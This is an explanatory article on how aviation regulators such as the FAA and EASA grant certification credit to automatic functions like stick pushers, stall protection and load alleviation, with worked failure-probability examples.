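# Relying on automatic functions to meet safety certification requirements when their behaviour is only partly specified

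## What does it mean for an automatic function to meet a safety requirement?

In certification, a public authority decides whether the design of an aircraft, vehicle or machine is safe enough to use. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft. The authority publishes safety requirements, and the maker has to show that the design meets them. Usually the physical design meets a requirement by itself, as when a wing spar is strong enough to carry the required load. Sometimes the design relies on an automatic function, which is a device or program that acts without waiting for a person. The design then meets the requirement only while that function works.

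Aerodynamic stalls illustrate the difference. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses much of its lift. On some aeroplanes the nose then drops by itself, which alerts the pilot and reduces the angle, and reducing the angle is most of what recovery requires. On other aeroplanes the nose doesn't drop by itself. Fehrm (2019) explains in *Bjorn's Corner*, a column on airliner engineering, that on jets with the tailplane on top of the fin, the wing shadows the tail from the airflow at high angles of attack. Makers of such jets fit a stick pusher, a device that pushes the control column forward if the pilot ignores the stall warning and keeps raising the nose.

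Either aeroplane can be approved. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) allows a pusher to make up for an aeroplane's inability to meet the rules on how a stall must show itself or how the aeroplane must behave in one. Giving the pusher certification credit means counting its effect as part of the evidence that the aeroplane meets those rules. But the pusher also adds new hazards. It may fail to push when the pilot needs it, push when nothing is wrong, or do exactly what its designers specified in a situation they never considered. Regulators have well-established methods for dealing with devices that break, but they have more trouble with devices that work as designed and still do the wrong thing.

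### The authority, the rules and the evidence

An authority approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's requirements for airliners are in part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a corresponding set called CS-25. The two sets mostly agree. Where they differ, a manufacturer that wants both approvals must meet both sets or obtain an exemption or equivalent concession, according to the preamble to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that most recently revised the US requirements for aircraft systems.

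The certification basis is the set of requirements that applies to one particular design. Requirements can change while an aircraft is being designed, and traditionally the edition that applies is the one in force when the maker applies for certification. New technology can therefore be certified under old rules. In 1957 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the US requirements, faced a large number of applications for turbine-powered airliners. Its performance rules were almost twelve years old, and it no longer thought them suitable for turbine aircraft. Ordinary amendments did not bind makers who had already applied, so they would have missed most of the new airliners. The Board had to issue a special regulation to cover them, which the FAA reprints in its flight test guide.

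A special condition serves a similar purpose for a single design. It is a requirement the authority writes for a novel feature that the general rules were not written to cover. Special conditions tend to come before general rules on the same subject. Until 2024, the FAA used them, among other means, to deal with new flight-control technology that part 25 did not adequately cover. It then moved much of that material into the general rules.

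Requirements set the goal, and the means of compliance are the agreed tests, analyses or standards the maker uses to show that the design meets it. The FAA publishes many of these in advisory circulars, which are not law. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's circular on aircraft systems, describes its methods as acceptable but not the only ones, and a maker may propose another. The FAA may also ask for more if it learns that following the circular would not produce a compliant design in a particular case.

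Authorities with the same goal can disagree about how to meet it. An unwanted push just after take-off could fly an aeroplane into the ground. Keeping the pusher switched off at low height removes that risk, but the pusher then cannot prevent a low stall. The FAA would not normally accept this remedy and wants the pusher ready as soon as the main wheels leave the runway. The summary in the FAA's draft revision of the *Flight Test Guide* suggests that neither a September 2025 change to the guide nor a second change, still in draft, affects this position. Transport Canada reports in *Stall, Compliance* (2023) that it has accepted pushers that stay off below 400 feet, depending on how the particular aircraft stalls, and states that its advice overrides the FAA's on this point.

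### Needed for compliance, extra protection, or convenience

How much a regulator asks of a function depends heavily on how far the aeroplane could be shown to comply without it. The stick shaker, for example, rattles the control column as the aeroplane nears a stall. The rules require a clear warning before the stall, so if the airflow gives the pilot no recognisable warning, the aeroplane needs the shaker to comply. In that case, the FAA wants the chance of losing the artificial warning to be no greater than 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) per flight hour, which makers normally achieve with two independent systems.

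The FAA also recommends the same shaker on an aeroplane that already buffets unmistakably before it stalls. No requirement depends on the shaker there, so it is a protective extra. If it breaks, the pilots lose something useful, but the aeroplane still meets the rule. Passenger entertainment systems and in-flight telephones belong to a third kind, conveniences, which don't have to work for the flight to be safe.

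The legal hinge is a section of part 25 numbered 25.1309. It does not apply to an aeroplane's own flight characteristics, but it does apply to any system on which compliance with the flight requirements depends. The FAA illustrates this with stalls: the section leaves aside how the aeroplane naturally stalls and covers a stall warning system that the maker uses to comply. So a nose that drops by itself needs no failure analysis under this section, while a pusher that makes it drop does. (Section 25.672, under the FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970), has a similar trigger for flight-control functions.)

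Since 26 September 2024, section 25.1309 has also divided equipment into two groups. Equipment that the rules require, or that could reduce safety by working improperly, must perform as intended in all the conditions in which the aeroplane operates. Other equipment only has to do no harm. For equipment installed for convenience, the FAA accepts a short list of checks that it will not start a fire, expose passengers to high voltage or interfere with systems important to safety. Optional protective equipment will often fall into the first group, even though no requirement depends on it, because a safety device that works improperly can make the aeroplane less safe than it would be without the device.

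A stick pusher may be necessary in some flap positions but not others. The FAA does not require one in positions where the aeroplane complies without it, arguing that the benefit would not justify the added complexity and exposure to malfunctions. The classification therefore applies to a function in a particular use, since the same equipment can be essential on approach but not in the cruise.

### How bad, and how often

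Once a function falls under section 25.1309, engineers list its failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The FAA grades failure conditions by severity, and more severe ones must be rarer. The last column of the table below gives the development assurance level, a grade for how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function.

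| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too stretched to do its job fully; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
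| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much more work for the crew; possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work; some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

Engineers calculate each probability as an average over the life of the whole fleet, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur on all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. The FAA also says that nobody should expect a catastrophic condition to occur even once in the life of the type. It forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, and very rarely lets a maker argue that a particular single failure is too unlikely to count.

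The FAA treats these figures as aids to engineering judgement. At the two strictest grades, it accepts a calculated result up to three times the figure. It treats meeting the figure as some evidence that a design satisfies the requirement, but not necessarily enough. It requires no calculation for minor conditions.

One function can have several failure conditions with quite different limits, and the stick pusher shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose the aeroplane's natural stall is unacceptable. A stall without the pusher could then be catastrophic, so the FAA wants the combination of a dead pusher and an actual stall to be no likelier than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Yet it accepts a pusher that fails as often as once in 10,000 hours. The gap closes because stalls are rare:

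10⁻⁴ (the pusher has failed) × 10⁻⁵ (the aeroplane enters a stall) = 10⁻⁹

The FAA's two published figures imply the middle one, which it does not state. If the pusher is there only to make the stall unmistakable, and the aeroplane would behave acceptably without it, the limit relaxes to one failure in 1,000 hours. Transport Canada uses the same two figures and adds a limit of about 10⁻⁷ for losing the warning and the pusher together.

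The 10⁻⁵ allows the pusher to be a fairly ordinary piece of equipment, because the aeroplane rarely needs it. A function that had to act on every flight, such as one that kept an unstable aeroplane steady, would have to reach 10⁻⁹ on its own if its loss were catastrophic.

The FAA sets separate limits on unwanted pushes. They may occur no more often than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. The limit tightens to 10⁻⁷ if a push would load the structure beyond the greatest load expected in service, and to 10⁻⁹ if it would exceed the higher load that the structure must survive without breaking. A manufacturer can avoid the strictest limits by making the device weaker or shortening its stroke. Fehrm describes the same trade-off for the yaw damper, which stops an airliner's tail from swinging from side to side. It typically controls about 5% of the rudder's travel, which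 is enough for the job but too little to endanger the aeroplane if the damper jams hard over to one side. The more authority a function needs, the less a manufacturer can limit it in this way. Fehrm's example is the pitch function of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Failures and errors

All of these calculations concern failures, which the FAA defines as occurrences that stop a part from working as intended. The FAA calls a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation an "error", which may cause a failure but does not count as one.

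The distinction determines which evidence is useful. Suppose that a pusher has two computers, and that each breaks down once in 10,000 hours. They are very unlikely to break down in the same hour. But if both run the same program, and the program has a wrong value for one flap setting, both will push wrongly whenever the aeroplane meets the conditions that expose the mistake. The second computer doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake at the same moment. The mistake also doesn't appear in the failure-rate calculation, because neither computer has broken down.

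Engineers used to find such errors by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly. The FAA still accepts this for simple systems with few functions. For complex or highly integrated systems, it acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the possible states of the system and the systems around it, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. Industry standards such as SAE ARP 4754, for whole aircraft and systems, and RTCA DO-178, for software, describe this work in detail.

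Development assurance levels set how much of that effort each function requires. They range from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. As the Wikipedia article *AC 25.1309-1* briefly explains, regulators tolerate undiscovered design errors less as the consequences get worse. A critical function therefore has to satisfy both the probability figure, which covers random failure, and its assurance level, which covers design error. The level prescribes how hard people must look for errors, but no error rate follows from it, so Level A is not equivalent to 10⁻⁹.

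Much of this checking involves comparing the system with its requirements. The FAA expects developers to identify all the requirements, validate that they are complete and correct, and then verify that the design meets them. If the requirements are wrong or incomplete, a system that implements them faithfully will have the same faults and still pass verification.

### Three senses of "partly specified"

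A function is partly specified when its requirements do not determine the correct output for every input it may receive. This can happen in different ways.

The most obvious way for a function to be only partly specified is for its requirements to leave cases out. Suppose a pusher is required only to push whenever the angle of attack exceeds a set value. That requirement makes no exception for windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aeroplane's speed near the ground, where the pilot may have to hold the nose high to escape. The FAA lets designers make the pusher disarm itself while the pilot follows windshear guidance, and also at high airspeed. But requirements can include only the exceptions somebody has thought of, so they may still leave others out.

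Other requirements take the form of a test to pass. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.201, Stall Demonstration* (1995), a pilot must stall the aeroplane in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, with the power off and with a set amount of power on. The speed must fall by no more than one knot per second, except in further turning stalls, where it may fall by up to three. The aeroplane counts as stalled when the pilot gets a "clear and distinctive indication", such as a nose-down pitch that the pilot cannot readily stop. The rule defines the test precisely, but it does not settle what a stick pusher should do at 50 degrees of bank, or when the speed falls by six knots per second. For a bare airframe the omission may matter little, since air tends to behave much the same within a few degrees of a test point, although it can behave unexpectedly in a stall. Software gives less reason for that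 confidence, because a program can contain a threshold that changes its behaviour just past the last point tested in flight.

Finally, developers can convey a requirement through examples in data. To build a camera system that recognises runways, for instance, they might collect many thousands of photographs, mark where the runway is in each, and fit a program to reproduce the marks. The result is a machine-learned function, which means that its behaviour comes from fitting to data and no engineer wrote it out. The marks specify the right answer for the collected photographs and suggest it for very similar ones. If the collection has no photographs of runways half covered by snow, the marks do not establish the right answer for those runways.

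Development assurance handles some of these gaps better than others. An engineer who notices an omitted case can write a new requirement for it, and a test programme can cover more speeds and steeper turns. With the photographs, developers can add pictures of snow, but a reviewer cannot find gaps by looking for missing requirements, because most of what the function is supposed to do was never written down. The FAA's demand that requirements be complete and correct depends on having written requirements to check.

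## What must be shown before an automatic flight-control function is accepted?

The requirements for an automatic flight-control function on an airliner start with section 25.672 of part 25, which the FAA adopted in 1970. Its opening condition determines which functions it applies to, and its three clauses concern failures. Roughly, the maker must show that the pilots will notice a failure and can deal with it, and that the aeroplane remains flyable afterwards. Section 25.671 adds requirements for all flight controls, and section 25.1309 adds probability limits. Some newer aeroplanes also need special conditions because their computers prevent the pilot from performing the standard stall tests.

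### When section 25.672 applies

The section covers stability augmentation (automatic corrections that keep an aeroplane steady) and other automatic or power-operated systems. It applies when such a system's functioning is "necessary to show compliance with the flight characteristics requirements", which cover how the aeroplane handles, including its stability and its behaviour in a stall.

Engineers can test whether a function is "necessary" by repeating the required manoeuvres with it switched off. If the aeroplane passes, section 25.672 doesn't apply, although section 25.1309 may. If it fails at even one weight or flap setting for which the maker wants approval, the function is necessary there and the maker has to meet section 25.672. This holds however small the improvement needed to pass, but the section doesn't cover a function that only turns a narrow pass into a comfortable one.

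Large helicopters must meet the same condition as airliners, under *Stability augmentation, automatic, and power-operated systems* in the eCFR (the online edition of the US federal regulations).

The FAA did not change section 25.672 when it revised its system safety rules in 2024, and as of February 2026 the section's opening condition and warning clause still had their 1970 wording. But the section also requires compliance with section 25.671, which the FAA did rewrite, so a manufacturer applying today must meet some new requirements. EASA's counterpart, CS 25.672, depends on CS 25.671 in the same way, and the FAA's 2024 rewrite brought the two authorities' versions of 25.671 much closer together.

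### Noticing a failure and dealing with it

Clause (a) of section 25.672 requires a warning for any failure that could become unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The warning must be clear in expected flight conditions "without requiring his attention", so a small light that the pilot has to look for would not be enough. The clause also forbids warning systems from activating the controls. The FAA gives no reason in the rule, but one benefit is that a false alarm will not move the aeroplane.

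This clause matters a good deal for a function that rarely acts. Pilots may feel the tail begin to swing if an aeroplane's yaw damper stops working, but a failed stick pusher changes nothing until the aeroplane is about to stall.

Clause (b) requires the design to allow "initial counteraction" of a failure without exceptional pilot skill or strength. The pilot must be able either to deactivate the system or its failed part, or to override the failure by moving the flight controls in the normal direction, such as pulling back if the failure pushes the nose down. The clause does not specify how long the pilot may take to recognise the failure, and it does not define exceptional skill. Anyone showing compliance therefore has to assume how the pilot will react, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption, as it later did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

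Clause (c) sets out what must still hold after any single failure of the system:

- The aeroplane must be safely controllable if the failure occurs at the worst speed or altitude, for that kind of failure, within the approved limits.
- It must still meet the ordinary requirements for control and manoeuvre within a "practical operational flight envelope", a range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions that the maker describes in the flight manual. That range can be smaller than the normal one.
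- Its trim, stability and stall characteristics may get worse, but not so much that it could no longer continue the flight safely and land.

Certification credit here allows an aeroplane to comply fully only while the function works and to meet a lower standard after it fails. The standard must drop after a failure because an aeroplane that met every requirement without the function would not have needed it.

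Clause (c) is awkward to apply to a stick pusher. A failed pusher leaves the aeroplane with its natural stall, from which pilots may be unable to recover on some designs. A strict reading of the clause would then rule out any single fault that disables the pusher. On a looser reading, the aeroplane passes because the pilots can complete the flight safely by staying away from the stall. The reliability figures in the FAA's flight test guide fit the looser reading better, because they are based on a failed pusher being tolerable and a failed pusher combined with a stall being catastrophic.

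### What sections 25.671 and 25.1309 add

After its opening condition, section 25.672 deals only with failures. Section 25.671 also restricts how a system may behave when nothing has failed. Under the 2024 text, the flight control system must keep responding to commands and must not hinder recovery in any attitude, or at any pitch, roll or yaw rate or vertical load factor that could occur. (Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight.) An automatic function that worked exactly as specified would still break this requirement if it opposed a pilot's attempt to recover from a steep bank.

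The European version is broader and refers to "any flight dynamics parameter". The Brazilian and Canadian authorities asked the FAA to use the same words. The FAA refused because the phrase could mean many parameters and would make the requirement open-ended. The American list is easier to check, but it omits airspeed and sideslip (how far the nose points away from the direction of travel). A function that hindered recovery only at an unusual sideslip angle might therefore satisfy the American rule but break the European one.

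Section 25.671 requires the aeroplane to be capable of continued safe flight and landing after any single failure, any combination of failures that the maker has not shown to be extremely improbable, and any jam that fixes a control surface or a pilot's control in position. The maker must assume that a jam can happen at any position the control normally reaches, however unlikely the jam is. Any further failures that could then prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The FAA excludes jams just before touchdown if the maker has reduced the risk as far as practical. The European rule does not include this exception, but EASA's guidance allows much the same thing.

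In 2022 the FAA proposed to delete the first two items and rely on section 25.1309 to cover them. Boeing, Airbus, several other manufacturers and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities objected, partly because manufacturers normally use different means of compliance for the two sections. The FAA kept the old structure but said the two sets of requirements are functionally equivalent for flight controls.

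Gulfstream, which makes business jets, objected that section 25.1309 contains no specific requirement for minor failure conditions, so frequent small malfunctions might not be examined properly. The FAA agreed and kept a sentence in section 25.671 that requires probable malfunctions to have only minor effects and to be readily counteracted by the pilot. That sentence would apply to an automatic function such as a stick pusher that occasionally nudged the control column, even if no nudge could endanger the aeroplane.

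One new paragraph requires the aeroplane to indicate when its primary controls are near the limit of their authority. The FAA added this because fly-by-wire aeroplanes, which use electrical signals to connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, have no direct tactile link between the two. Without the indication, a pilot might not realise that an automatic function had used up most of the available travel. The other new paragraph requires a control system with several modes to alert the crew when it enters one that significantly changes or degrades the handling.

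Beyond the severity limits, the main addition in section 25.1309 concerns latent failures, which are failures that nobody notices when they happen. Before 2024, the US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aeroplane in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. In a separate list of definitions, also added to part 25 in 2024, the FAA defines a significant latent failure as one that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with other specific failures or events. On an aeroplane with an unacceptable natural stall, a stick pusher that has failed unnoticed fits this definition, because a stall is such an event.

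The maker must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and otherwise minimise the time they stay hidden. A latent failure is exempt if the system would still meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions with that failure already present. The exemption doesn't apply to a pusher of this sort, because if the pusher has already failed, the catastrophe happens as often as the aeroplane stalls. At the illustrative stall rate used below, that is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

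A stricter rule applies when a catastrophe would result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The maker must show that further fault tolerance is impractical, that the remaining risk is remote once one hidden failure exists, and that the probabilities of the hidden failures add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. As worded, the rule would not cover a case where the stick pusher has failed unnoticed and the pilot then causes a stall, because the pilot's action is not a failure. It could cover a case where the pusher has failed unnoticed and an instrument failure then leads the pilot to fly too slowly. If the safety assessment relies on regular inspections to find hidden failures, the maker must list those inspections among the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations.

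### Failing to push and pushing by mistake

*Stick Pusher*, an aviation reference article, describes the device as a monitor and a mechanism. The monitor continuously compares the angle of attack with other measurements such as airspeed, load factor and flap setting. If the angle gets too high, a hydraulic or electro-mechanical actuator pushes the column. Either part can fail by doing nothing in a stall or by acting when there is no stall.

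Unwanted action is a practical concern. *AD 2026-12-01*, a commentary by the company TBX on an airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition), describes a problem with the Pilatus PC-12/47E, a single-engine turboprop. A test flight led to the discovery that the stick shaker and pusher could trigger wrongly during an approach, when the aeroplane is low and the crew is busy.

Many design changes that reduce one of these risks increase the other. Setting the pusher to act at a lower angle gives more protection against a late push, but ordinary manoeuvres and gusts will reach that angle more often. Filtering the sensor signal removes brief peaks caused by gusts but delays the response to a real stall. Phase advance, which takes account of how fast the angle is rising, recovers some of the lost time but makes the pusher more sensitive to gusts again.

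Manufacturing differences use up part of the remaining safety margin. The angle between the wing and the vane that measures the airflow may differ slightly from one aeroplane to the next, and the trigger angle also varies between pushers. The FAA therefore advises makers to test stall characteristics with these tolerances set to give the most adverse activation, and to check that filtering, phase advance and tolerances together do not erode the safety margin.

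The same conflict arises in deciding how to connect duplicate computers. *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)*, another reference article, describes the usual arrangement as at least two independent computers and at least two independent angle-of-attack sensors. The system pushes only if both computers call for it. The reason it gives is that failing to push is better than pushing inadvertently.

An approximate calculation with illustrative figures shows the drawback of this choice. Suppose that each computer, with its sensor, has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being inoperative when the aeroplane stalls and a 10⁻⁴ chance in any hour of commanding a push by mistake, and that the computers fail independently.

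| Arrangement | Chance of no push in a stall | Chance of an unwanted push in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One computer | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two computers, either can push | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two computers, both must call for the push | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Three computers, any two can push | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

If either of two computers can push the control column, a needed push is missing only when both have failed, so the probability of a missing push becomes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴. But an error by either computer can now move the column, which doubles the chance of an unwanted push. Requiring both computers to command the push instead doubles the chance of a missing push, but an unwanted push then happens only if both make an error.

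The first two arrangements exceed the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁵ unwanted pushes per flight hour and violate its ban on single failures that cause an unwanted push. The third easily meets both requirements, but it doubles the chance of a missing push. At 10⁻⁵ stalls per flight hour, that gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ stalls without a push per flight hour, twice the limit for a catastrophic condition. To get back to 10⁻⁹, each computer would have to be unavailable half as often. With three computers, a designer can reduce both risks, but there is more equipment to buy, carry and maintain. A software error common to all three would cancel the improvement.

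### Multiplying stalls by dead pushers

At an illustrative 10⁻⁵ stalls per flight hour, a pusher with a 10⁻⁴ chance of being unavailable just meets the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The stall figure is a rate, but the pusher figure is a probability that depends on both how often the pusher breaks and how long it stays broken before anyone finds out.

Suppose the pusher breaks at a rate λ per hour and the crew tests it every T hours. A fault is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it remains hidden for half the interval. As long as faults are rare, this gives:

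chance that the pusher is dead ≈ λ × T / 2

If a pusher breaks once in 10,000 hours and the crew tests it before every two-hour flight, the chance that it is broken when needed is 10⁻⁴ × 2 / 2, or 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by the stall rate of 10⁻⁵ gives 10⁻⁹, which is equal to the limit. If the crew tests it only every 100 hours, the chance rises to 5 × 10⁻³ and the product to 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the limit. To meet the limit with the longer interval, the pusher would have to break only once in 500,000 hours.

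*Stall Protection Systems (SPS)* notes that pilots normally have to test the system before every flight, and connects this with the preference for a pusher that fails by doing nothing. Such a failure gives no sign, so the test, or an automatic monitor with a warning, has to reveal it.

The multiplication also assumes that stalls and pusher failures are unrelated, which is doubtful in at least two situations. The first is when the stall warning and the pusher share a sensor. Pilots avoid most stalls because the warning alerts them in time, so a sensor fault that disables both devices makes a stall more likely and removes the protection against it. Transport Canada's separate limit of about 10⁻⁷ for losing both together helps, because the chance of a stall in an hour without either device could then be as high as 1 in 100 before the product exceeded 10⁻⁹.

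The other situation is icing, which can lower the angle at which a wing stalls. A pusher set for a clean wing may then act too late, even though every component is working. Suppose one stall in a hundred happens with enough ice for this to matter. Stalls without effective protection would then occur at 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the limit. A calculation based on component failures would leave out all of them. The maker can only deal with them by specifying what the pusher should do in ice and testing that it does so.

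### When the aeroplane refuses to stall

A stick pusher acts at or near the stall. Many fly-by-wire aeroplanes intervene earlier and keep the wing below its stalling angle however far the pilot pulls back. This is called high-incidence protection (incidence means angle of attack). A manufacturer can't easily show that such an aeroplane behaves well in a stall, because the pilot cannot stall it while the protection is working.

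The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Airbus A321neo XLR, a long-range airliner with up to 244 seats, set out what the manufacturer must show instead. The FAA explains that it designed its existing standards for less advanced protections, such as shakers and pushers. The XLR also has alpha-floor, which automatically adds engine thrust when the angle of attack passes a set value. *Stalling and Scheduled Operating Speeds*, a special condition for the Airbus A350-941 from the European regulator EASA, defines both functions in almost identical words.

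The protection on the XLR must have five properties, which Airbus may establish by flight test, simulation and analysis:

- No manoeuvre by the pilot may lead to a stall, and the handling must be acceptable.
- The system must protect against stalls caused by windshear and gusts at low speed.
- Tests must verify that it copes with any reduction of the stalling angle in icing conditions.
- It must be available in each abnormal position of the flaps and slats (the surfaces that increase lift at low speed) that is likely after a system failure.
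- Its reliability and the effects of its failures must satisfy section 25.1309.

If the design has all five, Airbus need not provide a stall warning for normal operation. This is a large certification credit, because one function replaces both the warning and the demonstration that the aeroplane stalls safely.

New manoeuvres replace the stall demonstrations. The pilot pulls back on the control until it reaches its stop, slowing the aeroplane by no more than one knot per second. The pilot holds the control there until the flight condition is stable, then recovers normally. The pilot does this in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, with the power off and with enough power for level flight at a specified speed. Alpha-floor stays on unless switching it off makes the test more severe. The tests cover every likely combination of flap, landing gear and speed brake positions.

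Airbus must also meet the requirements when the aeroplane slows faster. Without ice, the tests cover rates up to the maximum the aeroplane can achieve. In icing conditions with the anti-ice system working, they cover rates up to two knots per second. A further test represents ice that has built up before the anti-ice system comes on. In that test, the pilot slows the aeroplane at one knot per second and holds the control fully back for at least three seconds, with and without alpha-floor.

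In the XLR's tests, an uncommanded nose-down pitch counts as a failure because it would suggest that the protection had let the aeroplane stall. In an ordinary stall demonstration, by contrast, a nose-down pitch that the pilot can't readily stop is an acceptable sign that the aeroplane has stalled. Small attitude changes are acceptable as the XLR settles at its limit, but it must not pitch up abnormally, or roll or yaw without a command. When there is no ice, it must also not shake badly enough to deter a pilot from completing the manoeuvre.

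The requirement covers every manoeuvre, but only a finite number can be demonstrated, and these tests close part of that gap. Conventional stall tests stop at entry rates of one or three knots per second and do not examine faster entries. On the XLR, the control has a physical stop and the clear-air tests go to the highest achievable entry rate, so neither input can be taken further. However, the tests use a bank angle of only 30 degrees. For steeper turns and combinations of conditions that are not flight-tested, the claim that no manoeuvre can cause a stall rests on simulation and analysis.

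The protection does not remove the stall from the performance calculations. Many performance requirements use a reference stall speed, and the conditions prevent Airbus from setting it below the speed at which the wing would really stall in steady flight. To find that speed, test pilots may fly with the protection adjusted to allow higher angles than the production system does. Engineers note the speed V at which the wing first reaches its maximum lift coefficient, a measure of lift that allows for speed and wing area. They then correct for the load factor n at that moment. At a fixed lift coefficient, lift grows with the square of speed, so the speed in steady flight, where lift equals weight, is:

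stall speed = V / √n

If the lift coefficient reached its maximum at 120 knots with a load factor of 0.96, for example, the stall speed would be about 122.5 knots. Airbus gets credit for preventing the stall, but it can't use the protection to claim a lower stall speed than the wing actually has.

For any failure condition that Airbus has not shown to be extremely improbable (the 10⁻⁹ class), the rules on stall characteristics and stall warning apply again with slight changes. The aeroplane must then handle suitably at the angle of maximum lift and give a conventional stall warning. Airbus therefore still has to build an aeroplane that behaves tolerably near the stall, unless it can show that loss of the protection is extremely improbable.

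Pilots cannot override some of these protections, such as the high-incidence protection that the FAA describes on the Dassault Falcon 6X, a business jet. Such a design can still comply with section 25.672, which requires the pilot to be able to counteract failures. The section applies only to failures and allows deactivation as an alternative to overriding, so a design can omit an override for a working protection if something disconnects the protection when it fails. The proposed *Special Conditions* for the Airbus A350-900 require that failure of a protection must not create hazardous flight conditions. They are also meant to ensure a smooth transition into the protected mode and enough remaining ability to manoeuvre. These requirements do not help a pilot who needs to exceed the limit for a reason the designers never considered.

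Special conditions apply to one design at a time, so comparable aeroplanes can face different tests. Boeing, commenting on the draft conditions for the XLR, asked for icing tests in which the aeroplane slows at up to three knots per second. The A350-900's conditions used that rate, and an industry working group had recommended it for the general rules. The FAA kept the limit at two, reasoning that Airbus had based the XLR's flight-control architecture on that of an earlier A321neo, which had been subject to the two-knot limit. That precedent is a reasonable argument for treating related designs alike, but it is not evidence of how an XLR carrying ice behaves when it slows at three knots per second.

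## When do authorities give an automatic function full, partial or no credit?

Airbus may count the stall protection on the A321neo XLR in place of both a stall warning and the usual stall demonstrations, which is about as much certification credit as a function can get. A manufacturer can get partial credit for an automatic system that justifies a lighter wing, but the permitted weight saving shrinks as the system's failures become more likely or last longer. Air traffic planners get no credit for the collision avoidance equipment on airliners when they set the distances between aircraft. Some safety devices need no credit because the aircraft complies without them.

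### Partial credit for reducing loads

When a gust hits an airliner with load alleviation, a computer moves control surfaces on the wing to shed some of the extra lift. The wing bends less, so it can be lighter. Engineers design a wing from its limit loads, the greatest loads they expect in service. They normally multiply these by a factor of safety of 1.5 to get the ultimate loads, which the wing must survive without breaking.

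EASA's *K25.1 General* (2005), part of an appendix to CS-25, lets the manufacturer calculate the limit loads with the system working. The FAA adopted largely the same approach in section 25.302 in 2024, after previously applying it through special conditions. The FAA's rule for small aeroplanes is more explicit about the credit, referring to systems that "alleviate the impact" of the structural requirements or provide a means of compliance with them.

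The manufacturer has to model the system realistically, including limits such as how fast a control surface can move and any threshold a gust must pass before the computer reacts. EASA also requires engineers to consider how the system behaves above the limit loads, unless the design makes it impossible to exceed them. A system that ran out of travel just above the limit could give no further relief when the loads on the wing were highest, and the factor of 1.5 would then provide a smaller margin than it seems to.

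It is harder to decide how strong the aeroplane must be once the system has failed. The FAA gives the example of a rudder limiter, which reduces how far the rudder can move at high speed. If the limiter fails and the pilot makes a large rudder input, the loads on the fin can exceed those it was designed for. Before 2024, the general US rules did not require manufacturers to allow for those higher loads.

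EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 11/2004* (2004) sets a target that the joint probability of a system malfunction and a resulting structural failure should be no greater than on aeroplanes with older control systems. The factor of safety can therefore be lower for rarer failures. This target lies between requiring the full factor of 1.5 after every failure, which would remove most of the benefit of fitting the system, and ignoring failures, which would be unsafe.

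Engineers apply this in two stages. For the moment of failure, they start from level flight, assume a realistic response by the pilot, and calculate the resulting loads. The factor depends on P, the probability of the failure per hour. For the rest of the flight, they consider the ordinary limit manoeuvres, gusts and landing loads with the system failed. This time the factor depends on Q, the proportion of time the aeroplane spends in the failed state:

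Q = T × P

T is the average duration of the failure in hours. The end points of the two curves are the same in Europe and the United States, and between them the factor varies linearly with the logarithm of the probability.

| P or Q | Factor at the moment of failure (uses P) | Factor for the rest of the flight (uses Q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ or more | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ (halfway) | 1.375 | 1.25 |
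| 10⁻⁹ | 1.25 | 1.0 |

For the rest of the flight, the sloping part of the curve is:

factor = 1.5 + 0.125 × (log₁₀ Q + 5)

Suppose the limit load on a wing is 100 units with load alleviation and 115 without it. When the system works, the wing must withstand 1.5 × 100, or 150 units. If the system fails once in ten million hours and each failure lasts an hour on average, the probability of being in the failed state (Q) is 10⁻⁷ and the safety factor for that state is 1.25. The wing must then withstand 1.25 × 115, or about 144 units, with the system failed. It is already built to withstand 150, so the manufacturer keeps the whole weight saving.

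The credit depends as much on finding failures quickly as on preventing them. If the same failure stays hidden for 100 hours on average, Q rises to 10⁻⁵, the factor returns to 1.5, and the wing needs 172.5 units, the same as with no load alleviation. At a Q of 10⁻⁶, it would need about 158 units, and the manufacturer would keep a little under two thirds of the saving.

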